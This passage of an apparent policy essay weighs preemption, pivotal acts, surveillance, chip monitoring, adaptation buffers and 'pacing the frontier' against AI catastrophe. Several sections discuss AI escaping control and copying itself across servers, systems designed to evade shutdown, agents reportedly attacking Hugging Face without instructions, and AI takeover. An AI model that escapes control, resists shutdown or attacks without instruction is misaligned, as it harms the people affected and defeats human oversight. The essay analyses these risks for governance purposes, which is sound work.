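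Unlike strikes, limits also require rivals to cooperate. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race as a set of games and suggests that shared risks such as misuse, misaligned systems or the spread of AI to others could create the conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation. The more leaders believe that a rival's project could harm everyone, including the rival, the easier limits are to negotiate.

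### A developer that acts alone

Yudkowsky's version of early action is the pivotal act, in which a leading developer uses its own AI to stop everyone else. The window matters even more to a developer than to a government, because a developer has no police or army and its advantage lasts only until competitors catch up. But the developer's AI poses the same danger the act is meant to prevent, so the model needs another parameter, m, for the chance that it causes the catastrophe.

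With the original numbers and no chance to act later, the developer should go ahead only if

c + mH + (1 − m)q(1 − p1)H < qH

If the chance of catastrophe from everyone else is 15 percent, the developer should act only if m, the chance that its own AI causes a catastrophe, is below about 2 percent. If the chance from everyone else is 50 percent, m can be as high as 33 percent. If catastrophe is otherwise certain, the developer should act even if m is 87 percent.

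Yudkowsky accepts terms that sound reckless to most people because he expects nearly everyone to die otherwise. In *AGI Ruin*, he writes that he would take a powerful AGI that could carry out preemptive action if it had less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. That is consistent with his assumption, but for somebody who puts the danger at 15 percent, the same act would be monstrous.

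The leading developer would also be the one estimating the risk from its competitors and the risk from its own system. It has a strong incentive to overestimate the first and underestimate the second, and no outsider could check its estimates in time. A government that orders a strike may be biased too, but courts, allies and domestic opponents can object.

Opponents of pivotal acts agree with Yudkowsky that AGI could kill everyone, and that if the world lets careless projects continue, one of them probably will. But they deny that the first developer to build AGI must therefore stop the others itself. Before it has AGI, it will probably have systems with other alarming abilities, which it can show to governments and other influential outsiders who did not believe such things were possible. Those outsiders can then help regulate everyone, including the developer.

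They also worry about how such a plan affects competitors, even if nobody carries it out. People change jobs, so competitors will hear about it. Competitors who expect an attack on their hardware will hurry to finish first and take more risks with safety, and the developer that made the plan will hurry too. In the model, the plan raises both q and m.

Some of these critics think it would be wise to have ways of disabling large numbers of chips in an emergency, such as an AI system escaping onto the internet, but they don't think an AI company should control those methods. A company that used them without permission could expect the nearest government to arrest its staff and seize its AI. If the government approved their use beforehand, it would be state coercion, and the objections to a strike would apply.

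*Pivotal Outcomes and Pivotal Processes* recommends spreading the work over many people and institutions. It accepts that this takes more coordination, but argues that it may be more practical and involve less extreme risk than a single act. Yudkowsky would probably answer that such a process is too slow. His argument is strongest if nobody starts until the first developer has AGI, but governments can begin tracking chips and auditing developers before then. They can think this worthwhile without agreeing with him about the odds.

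## What can still be done after capabilities have spread

Early action may fail, or governments may never agree to try it, and thousands of people may then hold a model that can help with a serious attack. If governments should not rely on preemption, they need an alternative. They could try to police everyone who holds the model, prepare for attacks, or slow down the few companies building stronger models.

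### Policing everybody

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom imagines a world where anyone could instead set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, some metal and a battery. A government could close physics departments, but somebody would leak the secret or rediscover it. It could confiscate glass and batteries, but people would hide some, and sooner or later a few of them would destroy cities.

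The vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, no reliable body settles the most serious disputes between states, and people's motives vary widely, with a few people willing to destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. By devastation, Bostrom means the death of at least 15 percent of the world's people, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks nobody should be confident that it is false.

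Threats of punishment do not deter people who are willing to die, and reducing their number helps little. Bostrom guesses that halving it would cut the risk by 5 or 10 percent. If a single attacker is enough, it makes little difference whether there are 1,000 or 500.

So Bostrom considers prevention. In a scenario called the High-tech Panopticon, everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI software interprets the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom calculates that this system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 percent of world output. It would have to cover every country, because one that refused would be a haven for attackers. Other states would therefore need the power to force such a country to take part.

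AI makes such a system affordable, but not necessarily good enough. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit such an attack whatever the penalty. One in a million of the world's 8 billion people is 8,000. Suppose the software catches 99 percent of them and wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand each year. That is 8 million innocent people a year, about a thousand for every real plotter. If each alarm leads only to an hour's check, about 5,000 officers could handle them all. The 80 plotters whom the software misses are a harder problem. With glass-and-battery bombs, they could destroy up to 80 cities, which would be terrible but might fall short of devastation. A single plotter with a virus that kills billions would be enough to cause it.

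Bostrom himself warns that total surveillance could threaten liberty by protecting despots from rebellion and letting an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone. People who know everything is recorded might stop saying anything unusual. A world authority captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. Bostrom declines to say whether the protection would justify these harms.

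Bostrom argues that waiting until the danger is obvious to build a surveillance system could be too late, because the system would take many years to build and the warning could be as short as hours or days. He suggests building it in advance and leaving most of it unused. That would still make oppression more likely, because the next government would inherit the system.

The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable and warns against relying too much on governance. For AI, the falling cost of each capability supports Bostrom's side of that argument, though it does not show that defences will fail to keep up. It is easier to accept Bostrom's more modest proposals, such as having laboratories order DNA from a few closely monitored suppliers instead of buying their own machines to make it.

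### Watching the chips

Governments could monitor AI chips instead of people. Barnett writes that if somebody trained a catastrophically dangerous model, governments would have to monitor inference as well as training. Inspectors could look for prohibited work, such as weapons development or AI research, or verify that chips run only approved models.

Checking which model a chip is running is less intrusive than looking for prohibited work, because in principle an inspector could do it without reading anyone's conversations. But companies that adapt a model, as Airbnb has done, would need approval for each new version. Looking for prohibited work would leave companies free to adapt their models, but a person or a program would have to examine what users ask and distinguish a criminal looking for a way into a network from the network's owner doing the same thing.

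Either method covers only chips that governments know about. Kimi K3 needs at least 18 H100s, and most of its users rent time in large data centres, so monitoring could reach them today. If better techniques cut the hardware needed to a third each year, an equally capable model would need six of these chips next year, two the year after, and one in the third year. Inspectors would then have to monitor office computers, and the system would soon resemble Bostrom's.

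Monitoring the big data centres would still hinder attacks on thousands of companies at once, because such attacks need more chips than one person can easily hide.

### An AI loose on the internet

If an AI system escapes human control and copies itself from server to server, there may be no owner to arrest. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines three extreme responses that the United States might be able to carry out alone, at short notice and worldwide.

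The first option is to explode nuclear weapons in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Ordinary buildings would shield much of the equipment, and nobody could know how much without trying it. The pulse would probably do severe damage to power grids, which people would need to fight back. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of an attack on them.

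Shutting down the internet would slow the AI's spread but would also cut off essential services. It probably would not work completely, because the network has so many alternative routes. Releasing another AI to hunt the first would do less damage, but the idea is speculative and the second AI might also get out of control.

Vermeer concludes that none of these methods is likely to be reliable, and that governments should plan together before a crisis and, above all, prevent one. The paper leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, which could work well while the system is still in one place, so the first hours matter most.

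AI companies are building their own kill switches, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), but researchers do not yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade shutdown. A company's kill switch also works only on computers the company controls, so it could not stop copies of a published model running elsewhere.

### Preparing for the attacks

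Another approach is to let capabilities spread and reduce the harm they cause. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues' *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given capability at a given level of spread. They argue that controlling who gets AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and blocks good uses along with bad ones.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argues against long-term control in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She agrees with supporters of such control that AI could soon make it much easier to attack power grids or build biological weapons, that some people would try, and that a single success might be catastrophic. But she denies that governments can keep the necessary models away from such people indefinitely.

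Toner's argument depends on what a government is trying to control. The most advanced systems stay with a few companies, but a fixed ability, such as helping a novice engineer smallpox, reaches more people as it gets cheaper. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that controls on nuclear weapons were enormously costly but at least somewhat enforceable, because the weapons depend on enriched uranium. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking until the traces in a large garden were enough. Inspections would have to become steadily more invasive and would still become less effective.

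She proposes using what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time between when a capability first appears in a leading model and when it becomes widely available. During the buffer, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do, so they can train the operators of power and water systems, put the strongest models into security software, screen DNA orders, and stockpile protective equipment. Governments can lengthen the buffer by temporarily delaying the spread of a capability or by forecasting it earlier.

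### How much fits into a few months

Most estimates put followers about three to seven months behind the leading AI developers. Software companies can fix many flaws in that time. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in software, usually gives the maker 90 days to fix one before publishing the details. But customers also have to install the fix. Microsoft issued one in March 2017 for the flaw that the WannaCry worm exploited. The worm struck two months later and still infected more than 200,000 computers, including many in British hospitals.

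Suppose it takes 60 days to write a fix, and half of the remaining users install it every 30 days. If 100,000 systems have the flaw, a three-month buffer leaves 50,000 of them open to attack when the capability spreads, while a seven-month buffer leaves about 3,000. So for software, it matters a great deal whether the buffer's true length is three months or seven. Some equipment, such as old hospital scanners and factory controls, may never get a fix.

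Vaccines take much longer. Scientists published the genome of the Covid virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine that December, which was extraordinarily fast. It took about another year to fully vaccinate half of the world's people. Vaccines ordered for stockpiles can take even longer. The United States ordered a new smallpox vaccine in November 2001, and regulators licensed it in August 2007.

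A vaccine programme therefore has to start from a forecast, because one that starts when a dangerous model appears cannot finish before the model spreads. In 2025 Toner, citing an OpenAI test report, already thought that forecasters could clearly see models helping novices create known pathogens, so the buffer for that danger had begun. By the end of 2026, defenders had had well over a year to prepare. Protective equipment and outbreak detection systems are useful against many pathogens, so governments can buy them before they know which one an attacker will choose.

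Toner concedes that the strategy could fail. Several dangerous abilities might arrive together, the buffer might be too short, or somebody might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. The last case would leave no buffer, because attackers would already have the models.

Some people reply that defenders need no buffer because they will always have stronger models than attackers. Toner thinks this will work in some cases. But people still have to install repairs and manufacture vaccines. A reader of her post adds that using better AI for defence also takes preparation.

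Toner also suspects that many supporters of nonproliferation really want a delay of a year or two, partly because they fear that AI systems will escape control. She shares much of that aim but thinks they should state it openly, since the public otherwise hears a demand for permanent surveillance.

### Where adaptation fails

She does not claim that adaptation would work against AI that escapes control. People have long dealt with criminals using new tools, but they have never dealt with machines more capable than themselves.

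Adaptation relies on an interval when defenders know about a danger but attackers cannot yet use it. If the leading developer's newest model is itself the attacker, that interval does not exist, because the attack can come on the same day as the capability. Defenders would also be facing the strongest model.

*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* considers whether people could stop a superintelligence when it tries to do harm, instead of confining it beforehand. If that worked, it would also protect against a rogue state or company that used an obedient superintelligence to seize power. The post cites an optimistic RAND paper on designing safeguards for critical infrastructure, but nobody has tested such safeguards against a system smarter than their designers. In role-playing experiments where one person plays an AI trying to talk its way out of confinement, the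 human guard won only some of the time.

Preparation can still reduce the damage from several causes at once. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advises the United States to concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, without trying to win the race or restrict it. A power grid that recovers quickly is useful after an attack by a criminal, an enemy state or an AI system, but quick recovery would not be enough if the attacker kept returning and improving.

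### Slowing the leaders

Adaptation cannot deal with a system stronger than its defenders, so governments have a reason to act on the few companies that might build one. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive asked for such action in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), because AI systems had become much better at helping to build their successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without instructions. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet.

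He uses "pacing" to mean giving companies enough time to make each model safe and outside evaluators enough time to confirm it. He proposes that evaluators work inside every frontier company. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits with government help, and democracies would seek an agreement with authoritarian states to the extent that they can verify one. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, so an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk.

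Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) rejects a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The point about authoritarian states is a good objection to a one-sided halt, but it has less force against an agreement that both sides can verify, such as the one Barnett and Scher want. His other two reasons concern whether a halt is desirable, and they will not persuade people who doubt that anyone can build superintelligence safely.

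The November essay asks Congress for risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. Anthropic has promised not to use a new frontier model for research on improving AI until 14 days after training ends. According to Parekh's *AI: Dario's ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026), the company is also delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

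Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait for each new model absurdly short and wants development to stop. Häggström assumes that the dangerous stretch of self-improvement lasts six model generations, so 14-day waits would add 84 days at most. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. The real delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep working with the previous model while they waited.

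Limiting computing power might do more. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies disclose how they use their compute, independent auditors check the figures, and companies then move compute from capability research to serving customers and safety work. They estimate that a 15 percent cap on capability research from January 2027 would delay an explosion in AI capability by about a year. They think this is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover and would use the year to adopt stronger measures, such as MIRI's proposed agreement.

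Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports several of Amodei's proposals but objects that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence while trying to set a good example, which encourages others to race too. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in which rules Congress chooses, which is a reason for outsiders to check its compliance. The proposal to place evaluators inside companies would allow this.

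### Whether the United States can afford it

The main political objection is about competition with China. Thiessen (2026), in *The AI danger that matters most?*, quotes Chris Brose, president of the defence company Anduril, who argues that a country that fell behind in the Cold War missile race could build more missiles, but a country that falls behind in AI might never catch up if AI improves itself.

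In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, published in October by the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that America's real advantage is its AI compute, about nine times as much as China's, and not its lead of a few months in research. Pacing means running frontier research below full speed, for example by capping its compute, while still using AI widely.

More compute speeds up research, but less than proportionally. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab with 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart does research about 1.9 times as fast, which is roughly the square root. The American lab could therefore slow down considerably and still match its competitor's pace. The United States could also use far more AI in its economy and armed forces. If China has one unit of compute to America's nine and spends half of it on research, an American project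 that matches this spending leaves America with 8.5 units, 17 times what China has left. If three American labs each matched China separately, America would still have 15 times as much left.

Parrack adds that pacing may not slow labs much, because failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. It would also give labs time to protect their models from spies, who could otherwise quickly erase a lab's lead by stealing its models.

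Parrack lists three ways the argument could fail. One is that China might pool its compute while American companies could not. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) supports this worry. It finds that China can give enough compute to a few high-priority projects, even though its total compute limits how many it can run. If four American labs split the nine units equally and each obeyed a 15 percent cap on research, each would spend about a third of a unit on research, while a single Chinese project could spend half a unit. America would keep its advantage in using AI but lose it in research, unless the cap were looser or the labs worked together.

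Export controls might also fail. Anthropic has described two scenarios for 2028, one in which America defends its compute advantage and one in which Chinese companies use loopholes to get chips and catch up. It would be much riskier for a government to slow its own companies in the second scenario, so a government that wants to do this has a strong reason to enforce chip controls first.

Finally, the United States might lose its lead by accident and fail to recover it, as Brose fears. That danger is greatest if research speed comes to depend mostly on how good a lab's current AI is. As long as research speed also depends on the number of chips, the country with more chips can speed up again. But the US government would have to notice the loss in time, and it would be relying on the same estimates of Chinese progress that currently differ by months.

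Pacing also affects the adaptation buffer. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that slower American progress would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to copy or steal. As with a halt, the effect depends on how much followers borrow from the leader. If both sides slow to half speed, a six-month buffer becomes a year, but if only the leader does, the buffer for later capabilities shrinks and is gone after a year.

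### Which dangers preemption can still stop

Preemption does not lapse for every danger at the same time. The table sorts the main ones by what an attacker or developer needs.

| Danger | What it requires | Preemption |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking poorly defended companies | A published model and a few chips | Has lapsed |
| Expert help with making a pathogen | One copy of a capable model, and laboratory materials | Lapses once such a model is public |
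| Training a stronger frontier model | Tens of thousands of chips | Survives |
| A system stronger than its defenders that escapes control | Frontier training first, then any servers it can reach | Survives until the system escapes |
| Large-scale automated AI research | Thousands of chips, and fewer each year | Survives for now |
| A great power's bid for military dominance | Very large sites | Physically possible, but with a risk of war |
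| Specialised tools for designing weapons | Perhaps a thousandth of the compute that GPT-3 took | Probably never available |
| Dangers that nobody recognises before release | Any model | Never available |
| Damage from millions of small, ordinary uses | No particular project | Never available |

Preemption no longer works against dangers that require only a fixed level of AI capability and little computing power once that capability has spread. Governments can still keep laboratory materials from buyers they do not trust, fix security flaws in software, and monitor the companies that host models. They will also have a brief chance to stop each new capability of this kind before it spreads.

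Preemptive action remains possible where the danger depends on scale, because developers still need sites that governments can find. The United States can use its own law against most of the leading developers, but with Chinese developers it would have to negotiate, restrict their access to chips or accept the risks of sabotage.

There was probably never a window for preemptive action against three of the dangers in the table. A small specialised tool doesn't need a conspicuous data centre. A danger that everybody overlooks gives governments no reason to act, as in Bostrom's example of a physics experiment that destroys the planet after careful scientists approved it. Damage from millions of ordinary uses resembles his example of severe global warming, in which each person does a little harm and there is no single project to stop. Taxes, liability and ordinary regulation suit that problem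 better than force.

Automated AI research is the capability most likely to spread from one group to another. As better methods reduce the number of chips it needs, governments will no longer be able to find these projects by their power use and will probably need informants.
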